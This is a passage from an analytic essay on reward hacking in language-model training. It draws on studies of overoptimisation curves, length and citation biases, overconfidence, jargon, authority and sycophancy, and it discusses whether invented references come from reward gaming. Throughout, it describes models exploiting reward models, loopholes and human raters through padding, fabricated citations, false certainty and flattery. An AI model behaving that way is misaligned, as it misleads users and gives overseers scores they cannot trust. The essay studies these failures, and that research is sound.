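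6. **Penalties also hit honest producers.** In Xu and colleagues' model, penalising the marks of manipulation also suppresses good pages if good pages tend to share those marks. As the overlap grows, the best penalty shrinks, eventually to zero. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that checking can go too far as well, because every check will sometimes accuse an honest person. A firm that doesn't bear the cost of those mistakes will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts everybody's losses will prefer more checks and milder penalties. In training, a penalty for citing sources would discourage real references along with invented ones.

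Experiments with language models already provide some evidence for the second prediction. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models in simulations of real regulations with later amendments removed. In one, a traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's ticket rules. Whenever a model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training. Across 32 such simulations, the main model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that real institutions had later closed. In five simulations that ran for 100 rounds, it kept finding new loopholes, some of which were the old trick reworded to comply with the new rule.

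The set-up pushed the models in this direction by giving a strategy no reward if it broke one of the added rules and extra reward if it beat the best score so far. The models were also exploiting written regulations, not a learned score of expertise. The study is good evidence that closing loopholes one at a time can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary reward training.

### How a policy differs from a publisher

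Google can't choose publishers' aims. A casino reviewer wants commissions whatever the ranking system rewards. But a policy gets its tendencies from training, so its developer can make gaming less likely by training it on accurate answers, or training it to admit uncertainty, before and alongside reward training. In Wang and Huang's terms, this can strengthen the part of the policy's behaviour that doesn't depend on the score.

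A publisher's other aims can restrain it from gaming search rankings. A hospital that invents a doctor risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, whatever happens to its ranking. A policy trained against a reward model faces no comparable risk, so it is more likely to game its score unless training itself restrains it.

Publishers also compete with each other, so if one site gains visitors with a fake reviewer, its rivals have to copy it, find an honest way to compete or lose traffic. *Competitive Retrieval* proves that when publishers compete for several queries at once, they may never all stop changing their pages, even if they know the ranking function. A single policy has no competitors to keep up with, which should make gaming less likely.

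The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a policy's answers can be scored against one another. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven honest answers score 5 each and an eighth, with an invented reference, scores 6. The average is 5.125, so training makes the eighth answer more likely and the seven honest ones slightly less likely.

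The speed of feedback is probably the most important difference, and it makes gaming more likely. Berman and Katona note that SEO can take months to have an effect, which lets habits like adding author boxes persist without evidence that they work. A policy in training gets a score for every answer, so 500,000 prompts with eight answers each produce four million scores. A trick that turns up by chance in one answer out of 10,000 will appear about 400 times, which is often enough for training to reinforce it if it raises the reward model's score. Useless tricks gain nothing on average, so a policy should pick up fewer of them than publishers do.

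More scores don't necessarily cause more harm, because in the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, pushing the score higher keeps improving the real goal. Fast feedback mainly means that a policy will find the scorer's errors sooner than a publisher would, so a weakness that took the search industry years to exploit might take a policy only part of one training run.

A developer can also undo what a policy has learned, whereas Google can demote a page but can't make publishers forget what they know. A developer who notices invented references can halt training, return to an earlier version of the policy, repair the reward model and start again, or limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. These options make gaming less likely provided that somebody notices the problem, but a developer who watches only the reward will see it rise and have no reason to stop.

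Constraints on the policy may also do less than developers hope. When Liu and colleagues increased the penalties in their simulations up to twentyfold, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many of the known ones. In three of the simulations, they also used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, which made only a marginal difference. Three simulations are too few to settle whether the same is true for other kinds of reward.

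These differences suggest that the six predictions should come true fastest in reward training, where the policy gets constant feedback, and slowest in quality filters. A filter usually scores pages that people wrote for some other purpose, and those people never learn the result. Its early mistakes should therefore mostly be ordinary errors about which pages are good. Deliberate gaming should become common only once publishers have a reason to get into training data and some way to tell whether they have succeeded. AI search should fall in between, since publishers can see which pages an assistant cites but have to wait for the results.

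## Optimising against a reward model, 2020 to 2026

Reward training is a good place to test these predictions because researchers can increase the optimisation in steps and examine the answers at each one. They mainly do this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. A larger n means more optimisation, but the policy doesn't change. Reinforcement learning, the usual method of reward training, changes the policy. This takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the policy needs only one attempt at each prompt.

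Human judges detected overoptimisation as early as 2020, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*). They optimised several policies against the same reward model to different degrees, then paid labellers to compare the resulting summaries with ones by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

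The researchers also tried picking summaries by ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. This fits the prediction that features that are easy to game fail first, since matching words is about as easy as stuffing a page with keywords.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

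The usual measure of optimisation is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. For each answer the new policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average over all its answers. Suppose the old policy added a list of references to 10 per cent of its answers, the new one adds a list to 50 per cent, and nothing else has changed. The KL divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. (The logarithms here are natural ones.)

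For best-of-n there is an exact formula. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the policy's answers becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to reach the user. Averaging the logarithm of that over the winning answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling doesn't include the reward model, so best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 whether the scores are excellent or useless. Each further unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many answers.

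### The gold-model experiment

Human labels are too expensive to collect at every step of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

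The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The policy starts at zero. Roughly, a describes how much the early optimisation helps, and b how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that both numbers changed with the size of the reward model, but for reinforcement learning they could use the same a for every size. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n gives these results:

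| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at a²/4b, when d = a/2b. Sixteen answers give almost 80 per cent of the best possible gain, and getting the rest takes nearly 90 times as many. Going past the peak does little damage here, because the gold score is still higher at 60,000 answers than at 16. The score would return to zero only at around 200 billion answers.

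Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning could go well past the peak without an absurd amount of compute, because its KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and the KL divergence is 20. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

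The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about more capable policies, but the evidence comes from only two sizes of a model from 2020.

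Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because in that benign case of Goodhart's law, performance on the true goal keeps improving. Gao and colleagues suspect that the policy began producing unfamiliar kinds of answers, in which features that used to indicate quality no longer did.

The true reward doesn't always fall when an agent optimises a proxy. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

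### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Their argument starts from drawing answers at random and keeping the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The gain grows like the square root of log n, which for best-of-n means it grows like the square root of the KL divergence. But M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and even a perfect ranking of those could only identify the best of them.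 Beyond some point, the comparisons therefore provide no information to guide further optimisation.

The returns to data are therefore very poor. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles log M, so a developer could allow twice the KL divergence, but the achievable gain would grow by only about 40 per cent.

The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise, which makes the experiments more persuasive than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is uncertain. A straight line in M explained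 only 57 per cent.

This changes the practical advice more than it changes the picture from 2022. A developer can't use the same amount of optimisation for every reward model, because the safe amount is smaller for a model trained on fewer comparisons. The new rule describes the height of the peak but gives little information about how steep the fall is afterwards. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and left tests with human preferences and actual policy training for later.

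### Gaming without any training

Best-of-n sampling can exploit a reward model without updating the policy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Even a small fault in a reward model can make most of the answers it selects bad. Suppose a model ranks answers correctly except for the 5 per cent with the highest scores, which are actually bad. A single random answer has a 5 per cent chance of being one of these. The best of 10 has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the best of 50 has a 92 per cent chance. An accuracy test on ordinary answers would barely detect the fault.

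Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case by taking 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversing the true ranking among the top-scoring 5 per cent. Once n reached about 50, a rule that favoured high scores without always picking the highest gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on a gold model's labels, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some cases the true reward rose and then fell, and in others the proxy was so bad that the best choice was to ignore it.

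Their theorem allows the true reward at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This seems too strong. If a proxy were wrong only between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles of its scores, the true reward could rise, fall and then rise again once n was large enough to reach the good answers above that range. It is still reasonable to look for a single peak, but finding it requires true scores for a sample of answers.

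### Length, the simplest case

Length is the easiest sign of quality to study because a program can measure it exactly. It does indicate quality up to a point, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. Wang and colleagues class padding as an exploit of surface features, the form of reward hacking they consider most common.

Reward models already showed a bias towards longer summaries in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. Their larger reward model preferred the improved version 89 per cent of the time when the edit lengthened the summary, about as often as other people did. When the edit shortened the summary, the model preferred the improved version only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people.

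Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward during training came from longer answers. They sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, a set of questions with paragraph-length answers, training raised the average length from 100 tokens to 230. Among answers of similar length, only 2 per cent of the gain remained. The figure was 27 per cent for a set of conversations and 53 per cent for technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

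Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the original 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary reward training. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and may have favoured long answers. But a preference for length can't fully explain the result, because the longest of eight answers from the original policy won only 48 per cent of the time, even though these answers were longer than the trained policy's. Training for length apparently changed something else. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

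Developers have since made progress on length. Correcting for it raised one popular automatic benchmark's agreement with Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). However, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that policies trained against reward models still exploit a bias towards wordy answers.

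Their own method multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to other answers to the same prompt. It produced much shorter answers than standard reinforcement learning, with similar performance. The more common approach subtracts a length penalty, which lets a policy raise its score by writing short, bad answers. With multiplication, an answer with a reward of zero still scores zero, however short it is.

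Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy version of the correct answer. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, but usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the wrong one. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, marked the wordy answers down and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

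A length penalty can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a strong reward model, with and without a per-token penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty was responsible.

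This is good support for the prediction that a fix moves gaming to the next easiest feature to exploit, although it comes from one small policy and one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from reward training. None had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Researchers commonly test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a policy trained against it will write different ones.

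### What a gold model leaves out

Researchers can measure the curve if they treat one reward model, the gold model, as the truth, but the gold model can misjudge answers too. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, which is right, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which the gold model gave −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which the gold model gave 0.55. By the experiment's standard, the pothole answer was therefore better than the correct one, although results for single prompts are noisy.

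The gold and proxy models are the same kind of model, so they may share biases that a careful person wouldn't have. If both score invented references too highly, the gold score will rise as the policy invents more of them, and worse answers will be recorded as better ones. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. A larger gold model is harder to copy, but it still can't look anything up.

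People are also less consistent than a single model. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, policies trained on human preferences improved and then got worse, as did policies trained on simulated annotators who disagreed with one another and made random errors. The decline didn't appear with plain GPT-4 as the judge, so a developer relying on that simulation would have kept optimising for too long. Inconsistency isn't necessary for a decline, since Gao and colleagues saw one with perfectly consistent labels. But it may still affect where performance peaks, and a peak found with a synthetic judge is weak evidence of where the peak would be with human judges.

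Even a curve based on human labellers' judgements measures what they prefer. The labellers in 2020 could check a summary by reading the Reddit post, but a layperson can't check an answer about heart failure that way. For expertise, a useful curve would be based on specialists' checks of the answers at each level of optimisation, and it might fall while the curve of labellers' preferences was still rising.

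### Why search has no such curve

Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while a single policy moved away from its starting point. The decline of PageRank after 1998 was much harder to measure. Nobody can say when its usefulness peaked, or whether it ever became worse than useless, because Google kept adding other signals and removing spam while the web was also changing.

The cost of links also limited gaming in search. Best-of-n has a similar limit in the number of answers, but reinforcement learning mostly doesn't.

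Google's constant revisions have a counterpart in training. A developer can stop partway, collect fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k equal stages would add b × d × log k to the gold score, if a and b stayed the same at every stage and the distances added up. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, four stages would raise the score from 1.8 to about 4.3.

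They didn't test this, and the assumption that a and b stay the same is optimistic. A policy keeps its tricks from one stage to the next, and the new reward model will penalise them only if the people or models making the new comparisons recognise them. Labellers who notice padding can correct for it, but those who never look up references will keep rewarding invented ones.

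## Citations, confidence and other signs of expertise in model answers

Length can make an answer look good, and so can citing sources, sounding certain, using technical terms or naming an expert. A language model can do all of these without knowing more about the subject.

### References

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how references affect which chatbot answers people prefer. For seven weeks in spring 2025, they ran a public website where visitors put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for features of the answers.

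The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If two answers were otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage on the researchers' normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 55. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model open the cited pages and check whether each one supported the claim it was attached to. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so a reward model trained on these votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

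These are correlations, and nobody checked whether the winning answers were correct. An answer with more citations may also contain more information. Voters responded to more than the number of citations, too. Reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet the three best models won more than 60 per cent of their comparisons, which the researchers credit to reasoning.

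Language models react to citations less predictably. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. A fabricated citation raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Real citations also raised it in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points.

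Fabricated citations apparently made some models more likely to reject both true and false claims, whereas deference to the citations would have made them accept more. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose from 32 to 47 per cent on true claims but fell from 17 to about 10 per cent on false ones. Llama 3.1 and GPT 5.4 mini showed the same pattern. Three other models made more mistakes on both kinds of claim.

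Some suspicion was reasonable, because half the citations came from a different field than the claim. A law journal is a questionable source for a fact about chemistry, although citing it doesn't make the fact false. Khurana and colleagues also describe true claims with fabricated citations as the worst case for every model, but their own figures contradict this for Gemma 3 4B, which got 24 per cent of those claims wrong and 42 per cent of false claims with no citation.

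### A confident tone

A careful expert sounds certain only when the evidence justifies it, but reward models also favour unjustified certainty. Fein and colleagues took answers to factual and mathematical questions and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. A good scorer should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five reward models they tested scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 per cent.

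The researchers also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to the answers. They checked whether each reward model gave higher scores to higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. A policy trained against such a model gains little reward by expressing uncertainty, even when it is likely to be wrong.

As Lamparth and colleagues increased the length penalty in their experiment, average stated confidence rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. This side effect may have arisen because hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model probably gave them lower scores already.

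How overconfident a model appears also depends on how researchers ask about its confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27 per cent when it could abstain and 80 per cent when it gave a number. Researchers who use only one of these formats could badly misjudge a model's overconfidence.

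In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to judges with limited time, even though the researchers hadn't trained it to mislead anyone. They didn't separate the effect of tone from that of other things that make an answer convincing. Their result does support the prediction that scores will be unreliable on whatever raters cannot check.

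### Technical vocabulary and layout

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. In their example of jargon, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They made 100 pairs of answers for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair.

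Reward models disagreed with most people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon, and favoured the technical version more often than people did. The same was true of vague answers, which make many broad claims and few specific ones. The models disagreed with most people on only about 15 per cent of the pairs that tested lists, because people liked lists too.

The preference for jargon probably came partly from the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score advantage of only about 0.18 points. But if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon gets the higher score every time. A slight preference among annotators can therefore become a consistent preference in the reward model, and a policy can raise its score on every answer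 by adding jargon.

The disagreement rate exaggerates the problem somewhat because it counts a tiny difference in score the same as a large one. The researchers reduced the bias by adding training examples in which the worse answer contained the exaggerated feature. Disagreement fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but it rose by about 5 for lists, where the original model had already matched people fairly well.

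None of this work tested whether technical or well-formatted answers are more accurate in general. They may be, if people who know a subject use its terms. But in these pairs the technical version was supposed to contain the same information, so the extra jargon only made it harder to read.

### Experts and prestigious sources

An invented doctor on a website is meant to impress readers, but may also influence a language model. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding a line in which somebody endorsed one of the answers and varying that person's rank.

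A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 54 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly without help. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered this by only 2 points. The same suggestion from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36 points, to about 19 per cent, and made the model more confident. A correct suggestion from the physician raised accuracy by 38 points, but a correct one from the student lowered it by 13.

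Giving a physician's opinion more weight than a student's is sensible, especially for a model that gets nearly half the questions wrong. But the model can't check who is speaking, so anyone who types "board-certified physician" gets the same influence as a real one.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as other models, but their evidence is weak. They read the models' probabilities for each answer letter instead of letting the models write out their reasoning. Under these conditions, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored about 26 per cent on the medical questions without any endorsement, roughly what guessing would give. Another model's accuracy in mathematics rose even after wrong suggestions, which suggests that the added line sometimes helped for reasons unrelated to authority.

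Larger models also respond to prestige when they recommend research. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including three frontier ones, to pick the best of ten papers for a query. They then swapped the journals, authors' records and citation counts between the high- and low-ranking papers, but kept the titles and abstracts the same. The models changed their pick 39 per cent of the time, and the changes tended to favour papers with better credentials.

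Some of those changes must have been random, because the researchers used the models' default settings, which can produce different picks from the same prompt. But randomness is unlikely to explain most of them. When the researchers inflated the credentials of only the middling papers, 22 per cent of picks changed, including random changes.

Telling the models to ignore prestige reduced their mentions of it much more than its influence on their choices. A mild instruction even made the three frontier models change their picks more often. Anyone who audited only the models' explanations would have underestimated the problem.

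Models also seem to have trouble telling when an article uses a credential in place of evidence. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six frontier models to look for this in 50 news articles. The models flagged 30 articles on average, while trained annotators flagged 19, and the models reacted to surface cues such as the presence of an expert. The annotators agreed only moderately, so the exact gap is uncertain.

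### Agreeing with the user

Reward models can also favour agreement with the user, which is not a sign of expertise. Fein and colleagues tested this on questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing responses between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

The researchers could reduce the hedging bias by subtracting a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The preference for agreement was difficult to remove this way, because the change also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right.

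Language models acting as judges can favour flattery more than people do. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering version of an answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A developer who replaces human annotators with such a judge could therefore get more flattery.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

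The withdrawal shows that a large company's tests can miss this kind of bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

### Do models learn to invent references?

A preference for references doesn't prove that training on preferences makes models invent them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this on open models whose developers had released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, preference optimisation trains it on comparisons of answers, and a final stage usually adds reinforcement learning. The twelve checkpoints came from three series of models, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2.

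The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of them concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure works, and a third had no correct reference at all. Each model answered every question under four prompts:

- a neutral prompt;
- one that asked for at least two citations;
- one that preferred an admission of uncertainty to a wrong citation;
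- one that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

This produced 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations. Software looked for each citation in bibliographic and legal databases, and a language model with web search rechecked the 31,980 that the software couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented reference. An answer without references counted as honest.

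For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent at the final stage. Much of this rise came from models citing sources more often. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in only 5 per cent of its answers, compared with 76 per cent for the finished model, so the base model's low rate of fabrication isn't evidence that its citations were more reliable.

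Changing the prompt while leaving the model alone gave a clearer result:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Later checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. Fabrication was 28 points lower than when the prompt asked for citations, so the models were responding to the request for sources, not just writing more.

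Asking for citations also gave the models more chances to invent one. If each reference has a 40 per cent chance of being invented, the chance that an answer counts as fabricated rises from 40 per cent with one reference to 64 per cent with two (1 − 0.6²). Naboulsi later added three checkpoints and found that allowing for the number of citations greatly reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One of the new checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a finished model and invented more when asked for citations. With all fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points.

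In another experiment, Naboulsi built a careless evaluator to test whether it would reward this behaviour. It judged answers only by surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors and journals looked plausible. It preferred the finished OLMo 2 model's answers to the base model's 86 per cent of the time.

Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the evaluator scored 856 as ties, the finished model higher in 38 and the base model higher in 10. With ties counted as half, its preference for the finished model fell to 52 per cent. The evaluator was also artificial, trained on answers from base and later checkpoints rather than on people's choices. The result shows that a scorer could reward fabrication by counting references, but not that any developer's reward model did so.

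### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had publicly registered a more demanding prediction before querying any model. If models invent references because doing so is rewarded, fabrication should rise most steeply on the questions about obscure works. A real reference exists for these questions and an answer looks incomplete without one, but the model probably can't reproduce it, so the incentive to invent one would be especially strong.

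Fabrication rose steeply for well-known works too, and the extra rise for obscure ones was too small to distinguish from zero. With the original twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, or 54 per cent under its strictest correction for multiple tests, so that result isn't very informative. With fifteen checkpoints, the chances were 83 and 69 per cent, and the estimated rise was slightly larger for well-known works.

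Most of the increase in fabrication came before the models had learned from any comparisons, which also weakens the reward-hacking explanation. Supervised fine-tuning alone multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 10 compared with the base models. The multiple rose to 17 after preference optimisation and stayed there after the final stage. Preference optimisation may have added to the increase, but the study can't separate the effect of that stage's reward from the effects of everything else that changed.

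The exact rates are uncertain too. In a check of 150 citations, the system flagged 78 per cent of the fabricated ones, and 78 per cent of those it flagged were fabricated. One person supplied all the human labels. Partway through, the share of citations that the language model checking them flagged as fabricated also rose from 37 to 49 per cent, although tests found no sign that this affected the comparison between training stages. The large differences are more reliable than a precise figure such as 56.7 per cent.

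Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. The prompt experiment shows that finished models readily invent references when asked, and the artificial evaluator shows how a reward could encourage this, but no experiment has yet connected the two findings.

### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that a model lacks the information to reproduce a reference, so it generates likely words instead. This would explain why older studies cited by Naboulsi found invented references more often in GPT-3.5's answers (55 per cent) than in GPT-4's (18 per cent). It doesn't explain why checkpoints built on the same base model differ so much, since fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed information about the literature.

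The models may also contain information that they don't use. In one of the Tülu models, the smaller Llama-based series, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could tell which of two references was invented and which was real about 89 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The signal is therefore specific to citations, and it doesn't show that the model represents a reference as false.

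Instruction-following explains more of the results. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked for two, even if they are invented. This fits the jump after supervised fine-tuning and the strong effect of the prompt. It also fits the failed prediction, because such a model should comply on every kind of question. It does not explain as well why the later checkpoints invented references in about a third of their answers to the neutral prompt.

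Kalai and colleagues proposed a third explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. If the tests deducted half a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.35 points (0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5), so abstaining would be better.

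Kalai and colleagues' explanation overlaps with reward hacking, since the score is the cause in both. But their explanation works even if the scorer identifies every wrong answer, because a wrong answer carries no penalty. Reward hacking requires a scorer that mistakes an invented reference for a real one. In Naboulsi's study, the prompt stating that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any citation from 68 to 32 per cent. Scoring that punishes abstention could explain this drop, but so could instruction-following.

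To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training, as Naboulsi also concludes. They could train three copies of one fine-tuned model on questions that don't ask for citations. Copy A would use an ordinary reward model. Copy B would use the same reward model, but software would delete the references before scoring. Copy C would use the ordinary reward model and also receive a higher reward for admitting ignorance than for a wrong answer. The researchers would then test all three with and without a request for sources.

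| Main cause of invented references | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reward for looking well sourced | A invents more than B, even without a request for sources |
| Instruction-following | A and B invent at similar rates, mostly when asked for sources |
| Punished abstention | C invents much less than A, especially where no correct reference exists |
| Missing knowledge | All three invent at similar rates until they can look up the sources |

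The researchers would need to measure the share of references that are invented, as well as the number invented per answer. Otherwise, a copy of the model that merely cited more would look less honest. Several causes could also matter at once.

Because most of the increase in Naboulsi's study came with supervised fine-tuning, the experiment should vary that stage too. Example answers often contain references that the model has no way of knowing, and imitating them may teach it to invent references. Fine-tuning one copy of the model on examples with references and another on the same examples with the references removed would test this before any reward was involved.

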